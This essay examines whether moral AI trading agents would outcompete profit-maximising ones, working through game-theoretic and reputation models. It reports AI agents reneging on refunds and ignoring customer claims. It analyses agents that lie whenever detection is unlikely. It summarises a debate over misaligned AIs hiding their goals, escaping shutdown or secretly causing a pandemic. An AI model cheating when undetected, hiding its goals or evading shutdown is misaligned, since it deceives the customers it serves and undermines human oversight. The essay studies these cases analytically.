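# Whether Moral AI Agents Would Outcompete Profit-Maximising Ones

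## What it would mean for a profit-maximising agent to lose

An AI agent is a computer program, today usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal over many steps with little human supervision. Some agents trade for an owner, who tells them what to buy or sell and at roughly what price. The agent then finds a counterparty, haggles and closes the deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market of this kind, which the AI company ran among its staff. Its model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent then posted listings and negotiated without asking its owner for approval. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later met to hand over the goods.

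Economists have begun to ask what happens if AI agents spread. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) surveys how they might shape markets and what institutions those markets would need. One question within this subject is whether agents that care only about profit would lose ground over time to agents that behave morally, since traders depend on trust and lose it by lying, cheating and breaking deals.

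The question is harder than it looks, mostly because of how much "caring only about profit" can include.

### One refund, three agents

Suppose an agent buys surplus kitchen equipment in bulk and resells it piece by piece. A customer pays $40 for a coffee grinder, the motor fails on the second day, and she asks for her money back. Her claim is valid under the agent's own terms. The grinder is scrap, so a refund costs the agent the full $40.

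A profit-maximising agent ranks its options only by the money they bring, so it is amoral in the sense that right and wrong carry no weight of their own. How it responds to the claim that moral agents would outcompete it depends on how far ahead it looks.

A short-sighted profit-maximiser counts only the present deal. Refunding costs $40 and refusing costs nothing, so it refuses or simply stops answering. If her bank could claw the money back at once and add a fee, even this agent would pay, because the cost would fall within the present deal. Manthorpe (2026) reported a similar case in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model of that name, running a simulated vending machine business, agreed to refund an out-of-date Snickers and then reconsidered, since "every dollar matters".

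A far-sighted profit-maximiser also counts the future business it may lose. Suppose the customer brings in $5 of profit a month and will leave if the agent refuses her. To compare $40 today with $5 a month from next month on, the agent needs a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next month's income is worth today, allowing for the chance that dealings end. At a discount factor of 0.9, next month's $5 is worth $4.50 today, the following month's is worth $4.05, and the whole stream is worth $45. That is more than $40, so the agent pays. At 0.8, the stream is worth only $20, so an agent that looks just as far ahead refuses.

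Game theorists also call the discount factor the "shadow of the future". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), reading it as impatience or as the probability of meeting again makes little mathematical difference. The second reading is more intuitive for trade, and it fits the observation that people tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

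A moral agent keeps promises, tells the truth and avoids harm even when doing otherwise would be more profitable. It checks that the claim is valid and pays it, without considering the $45 or the $20.

So the far-sighted agent (at 0.9) and the moral agent both send the customer $40. Immanuel Kant described this kind of case in 1785, in a passage reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Do Your Duty*. A prudent merchant charges an inexperienced customer the same fair price as everyone else, but Kant gave him no moral credit because "his own advantage required it". Kant cared about the motive for its own sake, but in competition it matters only where it changes what the agent does or what others expect it to do.

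The agent's choice depends on detection probability, the chance that those who could punish an act of cheating learn of it. Suppose the agent can falsely tell the customer that she broke the grinder by overfilling it, and she will stay if she believes this. If there is an even chance that she learns the truth, the lie saves $40 and has an expected loss of $22.50, half of the $45 her future custom is worth, so the far-sighted agent lies. With only her custom at stake, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of discovery is above roughly 89 per cent.

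The calculation changes when an agent has a reputation, which is what others know or believe about its past conduct and use in deciding whether to deal with it. If news of its dishonesty would spread and drive away ten such customers, the agent stands to lose $450, and a 9 per cent chance of discovery is enough to keep it honest.

| The customer | Short-sighted profit-maximiser | Far-sighted profit-maximiser (discount factor 0.9) | Moral agent |
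|---|---|---|---|
| A regular who can see that the fault is the seller's | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| Moving abroad, and nobody else will hear of it | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |
| A regular who would probably believe a false excuse | Refuses | Refuses, with the excuse | Pays |

The moral agent is $40 worse off than the far-sighted one each time a customer is leaving for good or is easy to fool. To come out ahead, the moral agent has to earn that money back elsewhere.

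These are pure types, and real systems are mixtures, but developers can push a model towards either end. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) tested models on standard economic games and found that GPT-4o cooperated more than its incentives warranted, while the reasoning model o3-mini came closer to maximising its payoff. The paper then proposed a way to train agents towards either payoff-maximising or moral preferences, so somebody could run a contest between the two.

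Agents of any of the three types can also be classified by the actions available to them. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, define a moral AI as one that cannot cheat, so it needs no conscience, or any preferences at all. An unconstrained AI can choose to cooperate or cheat in each case. The far-sighted profit-maximiser is an unconstrained AI that chooses according to profit.

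### The prisoner's dilemma

Economists usually study the temptation to cheat through a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two traders meet once, and each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate (deliver what it promised) or to cheat. The numbers below are what the first trader earns.

| | The other cooperates | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
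| **Cheat** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. If the other trader cooperates, cheating brings 5 and cooperating brings 3. If the other trader cheats, cheating brings 1 and cooperating brings nothing. Cheating is the better choice either way, so two traders who each reason correctly about their own interest will both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. Taking turns at cheating one another would also be worse than cooperating, since each trader would average 2.5 a round.

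Ordinary trade has the same form as the prisoner's dilemma. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants Rose's red one, Rose wants his blue one, and each would most like to have both. According to the entry, any market for mutually beneficial exchange has to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

In a single forced meeting, a moral agent does badly. Against a profit-maximiser, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Against another moral agent, it gets 3, but a profit-maximiser in its place would get 5. Moral behaviour is never the more profitable choice within this game, so a case for the moral agent has to rely on something outside it, such as further meetings or a way for traders to tell in advance whom they are dealing with.

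Suppose each trader may also walk away from the deal and take 2, which is worse than honest trade but better than mutual cheating. A trader who expects the other to cheat now does best by leaving, since cheating back yields 1 and trading honestly yields 0. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes of games with such an exit, cheating is no longer the best reply to every move, and mutual cheating is no longer a stable outcome. A cheat can now exploit only traders who choose to deal with it.

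### Four ways to be outcompeted

People who say that amoral agents will "lose" or "win" may mean different things, and evidence for one claim is often not evidence for another.

In the plainest sense, a profit-maximising agent loses if it earns less than its rivals over the same period. The result depends a good deal on how long that period is. On the day it refuses the refund, the short-sighted reseller is $40 ahead of an honest competitor. Its lead then shrinks by $5 a month, and the honest competitor draws level in the eighth month. In an experiment that stopped after six months, the reseller would have won. Because the comparison is with rivals, an agent that cheats clumsily may also earn less than it could have and still earn more than all of them.

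An agent can also lose customers, which often goes with lower earnings but need not. A seller that overcharges tourists loses every one of them but may still earn a lot, as long as new ones keep arriving. In the game with an exit, losing customers means that more and more traders see who they are playing against and take the 2.

A third possibility is that fewer owners choose to run the agent. Software can be copied, so a successful agent may end up working for a million owners and an unsuccessful one for none, which has no close parallel among human traders. Owners might not pick the agent that earns most, for at least two reasons. First, they may want something besides money. In Ao and Wu's model, some people value mutual cooperation for itself and adopt a moral AI, even though selfish people, who keep their agents unconstrained, end up with more money. Second, owners may not notice what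 they are losing. Anthropic secretly ran parallel versions of its staff market in which some people's agents used a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger model negotiating and $38 with the weaker one. Yet of the 28 people who had each model in one of the two mixed versions, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one. This was a small pilot among volunteers, but it shows that lower earnings do not automatically mean fewer deployments.

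Last, an agent can go out of business because it runs out of money, a platform bans it, or its owner shuts it down. This is the most drastic way to lose and the hardest to infer from the other ways, since an agent with mediocre earnings can operate for years. Going out of business does not always mean the agent has lost, though. A fraudster who collects deposits for a month and then disappears may have earned more than every honest trader in the same market.

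### The central difficulty

The usual argument that profit-maximisers will lose shows only that agents which cheat too much lose money, and a competent profit-maximiser does not cheat too much. The argument is that cheating destroys trust, and trust is worth money, so an agent that cares only about money will end up with less of it. But if the customer's trust is worth $45 to the reseller, a far-sighted profit-maximiser has a $45 reason to protect it. It will avoid other long-run costs, such as lawsuits, bad reviews or a ban from the platform, for the same reason.

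In any given situation, a profit-maximising agent can do whatever a moral agent would do, and it also has options that the moral agent rules out. It can therefore earn less than the moral agent only if it misjudges which option is most profitable or if others treat the two agents differently.

If others treat the two agents differently, the moral agent must be able to do something the calculating one cannot, and the obvious candidate is being believed. Before a sale, both agents can promise a customer a refund even if she is about to move abroad. Once she has paid, the calculating agent has no reason to keep its word, and a customer who understands this will discount the promise from the start. The moral agent has what economists call a commitment, meaning it has given up an option in advance so that others can rely on what it will do. Ao and Wu build their model on this effect, noting that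 a constraint "can also change how others respond".

An owner who cares only about money could see a moral agent's advantage and install one. When Ao and Wu let traders refuse a partner, there is one stable outcome in which everyone, including selfish traders, chooses the moral AI because nobody will deal with them otherwise. It still seems right to count that as a win for the moral agent, because the contest is between agents, whatever their owners want.

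Anyone who denies that the profit-maximiser picks correctly needs a reason why such agents would stay short-sighted. The sums in the grinder example were easy because the example supplied the numbers. A real agent would have to estimate the discount factor, the detection probability and the spread of bad news for every claim, which takes resources. In a simulation by Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, AI shopkeepers that paid for their own computing time began dismissing refund requests unread. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette, in *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, that AI agents reproduce the "myopic" behaviour of people. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that natural selection had trouble producing people who keep their word only when their reputation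 is at stake, because the benefits of a good reputation lie far in the future. How strong this reason is depends on whether the mistakes last, and an agent that calculates better than its predecessors will make fewer of them.

There are three main answers. One is that far-sighted self-interest already produces honesty, so a patient profit-maximiser behaves much like a moral agent and need not lose to it. Another is that an agent bound by morality earns more than a calculating one, because others offer better terms to an agent that will not cheat them even when it could gain by it. The third is that the unconstrained agent wins by behaving well only when that pays. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes this argument about AI.

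## The view that repeated dealing already makes honesty the most profitable policy

The idea that far-sighted self-interest is enough to produce honesty goes back at least to Adam Smith. In his Glasgow lectures of the 1760s (*Lectures On Jurisprudence*, Online Library of Liberty, 2017), Smith observed that the Dutch, the most commercial people in Europe, were also the most faithful to their word. The English came well behind them, and the Scots behind the English. He attributed this to self-interest rather than national character. He reasoned that a dealer who makes perhaps 20 contracts a day cannot gain as much by cheating his neighbours "as the very appearance of a cheat would make him lose". People who rarely trade with each other are more inclined to cheat, because they may gain more from one clever trick than they lose from the damage to their reputation.

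Smith's best evidence came from dealings the law did not protect. English courts would not enforce gambling debts above £5 or contracts to buy stocks at a later date. Gamblers still paid even large losses promptly, because otherwise nobody would play with them. The stock traders of Change Alley had the same reason to pay, since a defaulter could lose his place among them.

### The condition for honesty

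Game theorists make Smith's claim precise by letting the two traders in the prisoner's dilemma meet again and again. Suppose that each trader cooperates until cheating comes to light, and that from then on both cheat in every round. A trader who cheats once gains T − R straight away, since it earns 5 instead of 3. With probability p, the detection probability, the other trader finds out, and from the next round on the cheat earns P instead of R. (In the bare game the victim would notice at once, because it earns 0. In real trade p can be lower, since a buyer may blame a bad result on bad luck or believe a false excuse.)

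Losing R − P in every round from the next one on is equivalent to losing d/(1 − d) × (R − P) today, where d is the discount factor. Cheating does not pay if this loss, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least as large as the immediate gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form of the condition:

d · p · (R − P) ≥ (1 − d) · (T − R)

If one act of cheating is unprofitable, so is a longer plan of cheating, because each undetected act leaves the trader facing the same choice as before.

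With the standard payoffs, R − P and T − R are both 2, so they cancel and the condition becomes p ≥ (1 − d)/d.

| Discount factor | Lowest detection probability that keeps the trader honest |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None is high enough |
| 0.5 | Certain detection |
| 0.8 | 1 in 4 |
| 0.9 | 1 in 9 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 99 |

In the game, the gain from cheating equals the loss in a single later round, so at a discount factor of 0.9 a trader will stay honest even if eight out of nine cheats go unnoticed. The reseller with the broken coffee grinder had the same discount factor, but the $40 refund was eight times the $5 a month it stood to lose. The detection probability needed to keep it honest was therefore eight times one in nine, or about 89 per cent.

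The condition shows that honesty can last once traders expect it from each other, but not that they will come to expect it. Mutual cheating in every round is also stable, at any discount factor, because a trader who expects to be cheated gains nothing by cooperating alone.

### Why an honest seller must charge more than cost

An agent caught cheating loses less if it can earn more elsewhere. If it can leave and earn 2 a round, as in the version of the game with an exit, it loses only 1 a round, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the detection probability needed to deter cheating doubles to two in nine. If it could earn 3 a round elsewhere, it would lose nothing, and no detection probability would keep it honest.

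Klein and Leffler (1981) pointed out in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* that competitive markets tend to create this last situation. Their model seems favourable to honesty. Buyers cannot judge quality before they buy, but they tell each other everything at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all of them. The firm cannot come back under a new name, though this assumption may not hold for software. The model also assumes that no court enforces promises and that managers "place no value on honesty per se".

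Even so, firms in this model always cheat at the perfectly competitive price. Competition has pushed that price down to cost, so future sales earn a firm no more than it could make in another business, and it loses nothing by giving them up. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. The better product then disappears from the market, although some customers would have paid what it costs to make.

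The remedy is a price above cost, which gives the seller something to lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare this quality premium to "protection money" that buyers pay to make sellers keep their promises. A rival cannot win buyers by charging less, because buyers know that a seller without a premium has no reason to keep its promises.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, analysed the relation between price and quality in such markets. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), gives a simple formula for the price:

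price = cost of promised quality + r × (cost of promised quality − cost of minimum quality)

Here r is the interest rate over the period from one purchase to the next. Suppose a good grinder costs $30 to make, a shoddy one that looks identical costs $10, and r is 10 per cent. Honesty is then at least as profitable as cheating only if the price is $32 or more. At $32, a seller that ships a shoddy grinder makes $22 once and then loses its customers. A seller that always ships good ones makes $2 now and $2 in every later period, which is also worth $22 today. This is the condition from the trading game, solved for the price.

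The premium can be larger than this. If customers buy a new grinder only once every ten years, and interest is about 7 per cent a year, r is roughly 100 per cent and the price rises to $50. Poor detection has the same effect in Shapiro's model. If buyers discover the true quality only one time in ten, r is in effect ten times as large, so even at 10 per cent interest the grinder has to sell for $50. Some customers won't pay that much for a good grinder.

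In Shapiro's model, honest sellers who collect a premium do not end up richer than everyone else. A new seller has no reputation, so it must at first sell its $30 grinders at the $10 price of shoddy ones, and the later premium of $2 a period is just a 10 per cent return on the $20 it gave up. Klein and Leffler reach a similar result with a model in which firms compete for the premium by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a sign, a logo or an advertising campaign. This spending works like collateral, and the premium is a normal return on it.

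Klein and Leffler add that their mechanism fails if a cheat can suddenly sell far more than an honest firm would. At 5 per cent interest, the increase must stay below 20 times the honest firm's output. They thought most products would easily meet this requirement, but their main exception was money, which costs almost nothing to print. An AI agent that can close thousands of deals in an afternoon may be closer to that exception than to an ordinary manufacturer, so the limit looks more important for software than for the firms they had in mind.

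### Reputation among strangers

In the cases so far, the cheat loses repeat business. Many traders meet only once, but Smith's argument can still apply to them if the next partner knows how they treated the last one. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, in which a third party rewards a player for helping someone else.

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, studied indirect reciprocity in a population whose members meet at random and hardly ever meet twice. In each meeting, one player can give up c of its own payoff to raise the other's by a larger amount, b. Helping improves a player's image score, and refusing worsens it. "Discriminators" help only those whose score is good.

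Consider a player surrounded by discriminators. Refusing to help saves it c. The next potential helper knows the player's record with probability q, and if it does, it turns the player away, who then misses out on b. Refusing therefore costs q × b on average, and helping can pay only if

q > c/b

The chance of knowing a partner's record (q) must exceed the helper's loss (c) divided by the recipient's gain (b). If the helper loses 1 and the recipient gains 5, more than one partner in five must know the record. Players must also have enough encounters to benefit from a good reputation. In Nowak and Sigmund's full calculation, the average number of rounds must exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). In the example, that is more than three rounds if 40 per cent of partners know the record, and more than nine if only 25 per cent do.

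Cooperation is harder to sustain in larger groups. In one set of simulations, an average of ten randomly chosen players observed each act, and helping gave the recipient ten times what the helper gave up. Cooperative strategies made up 90 per cent of the population in groups of 20, 47 per cent in groups of 50 and 18 per cent in groups of 100. In a larger group, ten observers are a smaller share of a player's possible future partners.

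Another weakness of simple image scoring is that a player who refuses to help a known cheat damages its own score. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, later theorists found that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable once players sometimes make mistakes. Better rules also consider whom a player refused, so that turning away a cheat does not harm the player's reputation.

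In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and colleagues (2025) derived the exact condition for such rules to sustain cooperation when mistakes are common. The increase in the chance of a good name from helping, multiplied by the long-run value of a good name, must exceed the cost of helping. Under the simpler rules, a good name is worth b, the benefit of being helped once. If b is twice the cost, cooperation survives as long as the community assigns the wrong reputation less than a quarter of the time. The result assumes that everyone sees the same reputations, which is more realistic for a platform with public ratings than for gossip.

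### An AI that wants paperclips

None of these models depends on what the traders ultimately want. Matthew Barnett applied the same reasoning to AI in 2024, in *Consider granting AIs freedom*. He expects some AI agents to have goals that humans do not share while they are still too weak to take over the world. If people deny these agents any legal standing and can shut them down at will, the agents have a reason to hide their goals and try to escape. Barnett argues that most of them will do better by working openly within the law if they can own property and make contracts.

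Barnett's example is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips. At roughly human ability, it would take a large risk by stealing or committing fraud, because someone might imprison or deactivate it, and it could then no longer buy or make paperclips. It would do better to earn money and order paperclips. He makes an exception for agents that value theft for its own sake, which he thinks are rare.

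In the discussion under the post, a critic replied that a competent AI will look for a way around any law that blocks its goals. His example was an AI that could double its expected wealth by secretly releasing a pandemic, with a 40 per cent chance of being found out. The AI would do it if the expected gain were still positive after allowing for that chance.

Barnett and his critic can both accept the condition for honesty. They disagree about what numbers to put into it, especially how often a capable agent will find a crime that is both lucrative and hard to detect. Barnett's case looks strongest for routine commerce, where the gain from any one fraud is modest compared with years of lawful income. It also assumes that the AI needs other people's goods and consent, so it loses its force if the AI can do without trade.

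### Which agents lose

If this reasoning is right, the short-sighted cheat loses but the far-sighted profit-maximiser does not. For the trading game, the table gives the present value of each agent's earnings at a discount factor of 0.9, assuming its partners cooperate until they learn of any cheating.

| | Every cheat comes to light | One cheat in 20 comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted profit-maximiser | 14 | 37.6 |
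| Far-sighted profit-maximiser | 30 | 37.6 |
| Moral agent | 30 | 30 |

When detection is certain, the short-sighted agent takes 5 once and then earns 1 a round, ending with less than half of what each of the others earns. The far-sighted agent cooperates throughout, so it earns as much as the moral agent. When only one cheat in 20 is detected, which is below the threshold of one in nine, the far-sighted agent cheats until someone catches it and earns more than the moral agent.

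So the argument gives no reason to expect moral agents to outcompete far-sighted profit-maximisers. The two earn the same if honesty is the most profitable policy; otherwise the moral agent earns less. It cannot make up the difference, because partners in these models treat it no better than a calculating agent with the same record. Klein and Leffler's model also depends on its honest firms being profit-maximisers.

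People who hold this view can accept that result. They claim that honest dealing in markets does not require moral agents, as long as cheating is visible enough and traders care enough about the future. How much a firm loses when its dishonesty is exposed is an empirical question.

### Last rounds, rare deals and hidden quality

The condition also implies that self-interest stops producing honesty when traders know which deal will be their last. Suppose two traders know that they will make exactly ten deals. In the tenth, they have no future business to protect, so both cheat. Both know this in advance, so honesty in the ninth deal cannot earn them an honest tenth, and they cheat in the ninth as well. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first. Klein and Leffler note that no premium is large enough to prevent this if buyers know when a firm will stop producing.

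Their reply is that buyers rarely know such a date. If every deal has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the discount factor falls to 0.9 at most, still far above 0.5. Buyers will sometimes meet a firm in its final period and get a bad product, but buying can still be worthwhile on average. This is a good answer for an established company with no plans to close, but a weaker one for an AI agent on a fixed contract, whose customers may know the end date. If only the agent knows it, customers will go on trusting the agent, and it can cheat them in the last deals.

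Repeated dealing gives little incentive for honesty when deals are rare, because the next one is too far away to matter. Smith's example was diplomacy. Nations make treaties with each other only two or three times a century, so they may gain more from one fraud than they lose from a bad name. He thought France had had a bad name since Louis XIV without suffering for it. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, a dollar 33 years from now is worth about 20 cents today. The discount factor between treaties is therefore about 0.2, which is too low to make honesty the more profitable policy in the standard game, even if fraud were certain to be detected. For Smith's merchant with 20 contracts a day, the discount factor between one deal and the next is almost 1.

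Defenders answer that traders can organise themselves to deal with each other more often. A traveller may pass through a town only once but eat at branches of the same restaurant chain every month. If one bad meal puts him off the whole chain, and the chain can discipline its branches, each branch has a strong reason to serve him well. Klein and Leffler make the same point about a company that sells many products, since customers disappointed by one may stop buying the others. Indirect reciprocity has a similar effect among strangers if enough of them know each other's records.

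Repeated dealing encourages honesty less effectively when quality is hidden. A customer can tell quickly whether a grinder works, but may never learn whether its safety cut-out would have stopped a fire. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, showed that reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good quality only after a delay. If sellers choose their quality once and for all, they choose a lower level than they would if buyers could see it.

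Rogerson (1983), in *Reputation and Product Quality*, gives defenders of this view a partial reply. Even if customers can judge a product only imperfectly after using it, better firms end up with more customers, because fewer leave dissatisfied and word of mouth brings in more new ones. But this requires the difference in quality to show up at least occasionally. If it never does, the detection probability is zero, and no discount factor below 1 will make honesty more profitable.

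Outside enforcement can help in some of these cases. Klein and Leffler expect ordinary contracts with legal penalties to be cheaper than a premium when a court can easily measure what the seller delivered. Such penalties can also deter cheating in a last round, when the seller has no future business to lose. Shapiro's working paper shows that a legal minimum standard reduces the premium, because a seller who cheats by dropping to the minimum saves less. In the grinder example, if the worst legal grinder costs $20 to make instead of $10, the premium at 10 per cent interest drops from $2 to $1. For hidden defects, however, the court or inspector must be able to detect what customers missed.

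## The view that a binding morality earns more than calculation

Self-interest will not keep an agent honest when a deal is the last one with a partner, when deals are rare, or when the partner cannot judge the quality of what is sold. Partners can foresee this, so many such deals never happen. The stronger case for moral agents is that an agent known to keep its word even when cheating is more profitable would get deals that a calculating agent could not.

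Suppose a restaurant owner is closing down and leaving the country. Her kitchen equipment would fetch $10,000 if sold piece by piece over several months, but a scrap dealer offers her $6,000 today. She could leave everything with the reseller for a 10 per cent commission, but she would have no way to check what each item sold for. A far-sighted profit-maximiser would report low prices and keep the difference. She can predict this whatever the reseller promises, so she goes to the scrap dealer and the reseller earns nothing. If she knows that the reseller is a moral agent, she leaves the equipment with it and receives $9,000, and the reseller earns $1,000. That commission covers 25 of the $40 refunds that the moral agent gives to customers who will never come back.

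All this depends on her being able to tell the two agents apart.

### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier made the best-known version of this argument in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he attacked the theory that it is always rational to maximise one's own utility. As Darwall summarises the objection, the theory is in a way self-defeating. People who follow it often do worse, by its own standard, than people who feel bound to keep mutually beneficial agreements, because others will often make such agreements only with people who feel bound to keep them.

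Gauthier called an agent that maximises case by case a straightforward maximiser, and one that keeps such agreements a constrained maximiser. The constrained maximiser is less generous than the moral agent of the earlier sections, because it cooperates only with partners it expects to cooperate too. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* describes its moral behaviour as reserved for "those similarly disposed".

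How well this works depends on how accurately agents can judge each other's dispositions. If everyone's disposition is obvious, constrained maximisers get 3 from each other and 1 from everyone else, while straightforward maximisers get 1 from everybody. If dispositions are hidden, a straightforward maximiser gets 5 from any constrained one that cooperates with it. Gauthier thought real people were "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

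He turned this into a condition with three quantities. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximiser takes a straightforward one for its own kind and gets cheated. All other meetings end in mutual cheating. With the standard payoffs, the average earnings are:

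constrained maximiser: 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q

straightforward maximiser: 1 + 4rq

Both start from the 1 that mutual cheating brings. Successful cooperation adds 2, being cheated takes away 1, and cheating a cooperator adds 4. The constrained maximiser earns more if

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/(2r)

| Share of constrained maximisers | How many times larger than q must p be? |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 2.1 |
| 50 per cent | 2.5 |
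| 10 per cent | 6.5 |
| 1 per cent | 51.5 |

If half the population is constrained and constrained agents recognise each other three times out of four, they can tolerate being fooled in up to 30 per cent of their meetings with straightforward maximisers. If only 1 per cent of the population is constrained, that limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. A few moral agents entering a market of cheats therefore need to be far better judges of character than moral agents who are already common.

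Philosophers have argued mostly about Gauthier's claim that if it is rational to acquire a disposition to keep promises, it is also rational to act on it, even when the partner has already delivered and cheating would be more profitable. One can accept that it is rational to acquire the disposition but deny that it is rational to act on it in such cases. This dispute matters less for competition between software agents, because a developer can install the disposition without having to persuade the agent in each deal that keeping its promise is rational. It would matter more if the agent could revise its own dispositions.

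### Frank's visible conscience

The economist Robert Frank suggested that people might read each other through signs such as a blush, which can embarrass someone by giving away a lie. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, Frank (1987) argued that being known as someone who blushes can still be a great advantage. His paper models tastes that develop because they help people bind themselves to actions that will later look unattractive. A conscience is one such taste, and it works as a commitment because it is hard to switch off and, he argued, hard to fake.

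Frank's 1988 book, *Passions Within Reason*, gives an example in which two cooperators who deal with each other get 4 each, and two cheats get 2 each. If a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 6 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperators can pay 1 to check a potential partner's character, and the check is always right.

A cooperator who checks deals only with other cooperators and keeps 4 − 1 = 3. One who does not check deals with whoever comes along. If h is the share of cooperators, the one who does not check gets 4 with probability h and 0 otherwise, or 4h on average. Checking is worthwhile as long as 3 is more than 4h, or h is below 75 per cent.

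| Share of cooperators | What cooperators do | Cooperators earn | Cheats earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | Check | 3 | 2 |
| 70 per cent | Check | 3 | 2 |
| 80 per cent | Trust everyone | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 90 per cent | Trust everyone | 3.6 | 5.6 |

When cooperators make up less than 75 per cent of the population, they check their partners, so the cheats can deal only with each other. The cheats therefore earn less than the cooperators, and their share shrinks. Above 75 per cent, cooperators would lose more by checking than they would gain, so they stop. The cheats then get 6h + 2(1 − h), where h is the cooperators' share of the population, and the cheats' share grows. The population therefore settles at 75 per cent cooperators.

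*Explaining Tastes*, a chapter of the instructor's manual for Frank's microeconomics textbook, works through the same model with payoffs of 6, 4, 8 and 0 and goggles that reveal character at a cost of 1. In this version, the population settles at five-sixths cooperators. The manual also shows that cooperators die out if cheats earn more among themselves than cooperators have left after paying for the goggles. In the 1988 example, that would happen if a check cost more than 2.

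When cheated cooperators get nothing, the share of cooperators settles at 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a check to the payoff from mutual cooperation. With a payoff of 4, cutting the cost of a check from 1 to 0.2 would raise that share from 75 to 95 per cent, but cheats would disappear completely only if checking were free.

Frank's example shows that honest agents can survive in deals where cheating has no later consequences, which self-interest alone could not explain. It does not show that they earn more than cheats, as people sometimes conclude. The moral agents hold three-quarters of the market at the resting point, but both types earn the same on average there, because if one earned more, its share would still be growing.

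### Can people tell?

Frank's favourite evidence is a thought experiment, repeated in *Ruthless Self-Interest Is Not a Good Business Strategy*. You have lost an envelope with your name on it and $10,000 in cash inside. Can you think of anyone outside your family who would certainly return it? Most people can, and usually name an old friend. They have probably never seen this friend pass such a test, and a friend who had failed one would not have told them. Frank concludes that people believe they can judge character directly. If they are right, an honest person is very valuable in any job that requires trust.

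The game theorist Ken Binmore (2006) was unimpressed by both Frank's and Gauthier's versions of the idea that people reliably signal their dispositions. He regarded it as an old argument that its opponents had already answered.

Laboratory evidence supports about half of Frank's argument. In experiments where people could make each other promises face to face before playing a prisoner's dilemma, they predicted their partner's choice better than chance. But Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that selfish players still earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to. (In biology, a "green beard" is a visible mark that would let cooperators find each other.) These findings can both be true because predicting better than chance only makes p larger than q, whereas Gauthier's condition, with the standard payoffs, requires p to be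 more than twice as large as q, and much more than that where cooperators are rare. Frank replied in the same issue of the journal with *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, but the result is awkward for him by his own standard. He had proposed that economists should add a taste to their models only if they can plausibly show that it does not hold people back in competition for resources.

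A conscience may also be profitable even when nobody can see it. In a review of the 1988 book, Collins (2012) doubts that emotions are very hard to fake, but singles out Frank's argument that guilt offsets the human tendency to give too much weight to the present. In the case of the broken coffee grinder, a seller that ought to use a discount factor of 0.9 but behaves as if it were 0.8 will refuse the $40 refund and end up $5 worse off. A seller with a conscience pays the refund and avoids that loss. *Trust and Cooperation*, an essay by an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, similarly argues that a machine will exploit its partners and discourage them from cooperating later if the measure it maximises leaves out trust. Both arguments show an advantage only over agents that calculate badly.

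### Responsible firms

Frank extended the argument from people to companies. Milton Friedman had objected that managers who pursue wider social goals, for example by polluting less than the law allows, are spending other people's money. Firms run this way have higher costs, so they should lose to firms that care only about shareholders. In *Can Socially Responsible Firms Survive in a Competitive Environment?*, Frank (1996) replied that a responsible firm can solve commitment problems with employees, customers and other firms, which an opportunistic rival cannot do.

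He thinks the advantage with employees is probably the most important. Most people want to feel that their work is useful, or at least harmless, and a firm that can credibly offer this can more easily recruit and keep good staff. If its employees accept 5 per cent less pay than a rival's, and wages are half of costs, the firm saves 2.5 per cent of its costs, which it can spend on behaving well and still match the rival. Customers may also prefer a responsible firm, even when they know that their own purchases are too small to change anything. Other firms can offer it terms that would be reckless to offer an opportunist.

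Part of this advantage would disappear if AI agents did the work. A business run by software has few employees to recruit, and its agents do not accept lower pay to work for a firm they approve of. Customers' preference for the firm and suppliers' trust in it could survive, but both depend on outsiders knowing what the firm is like.

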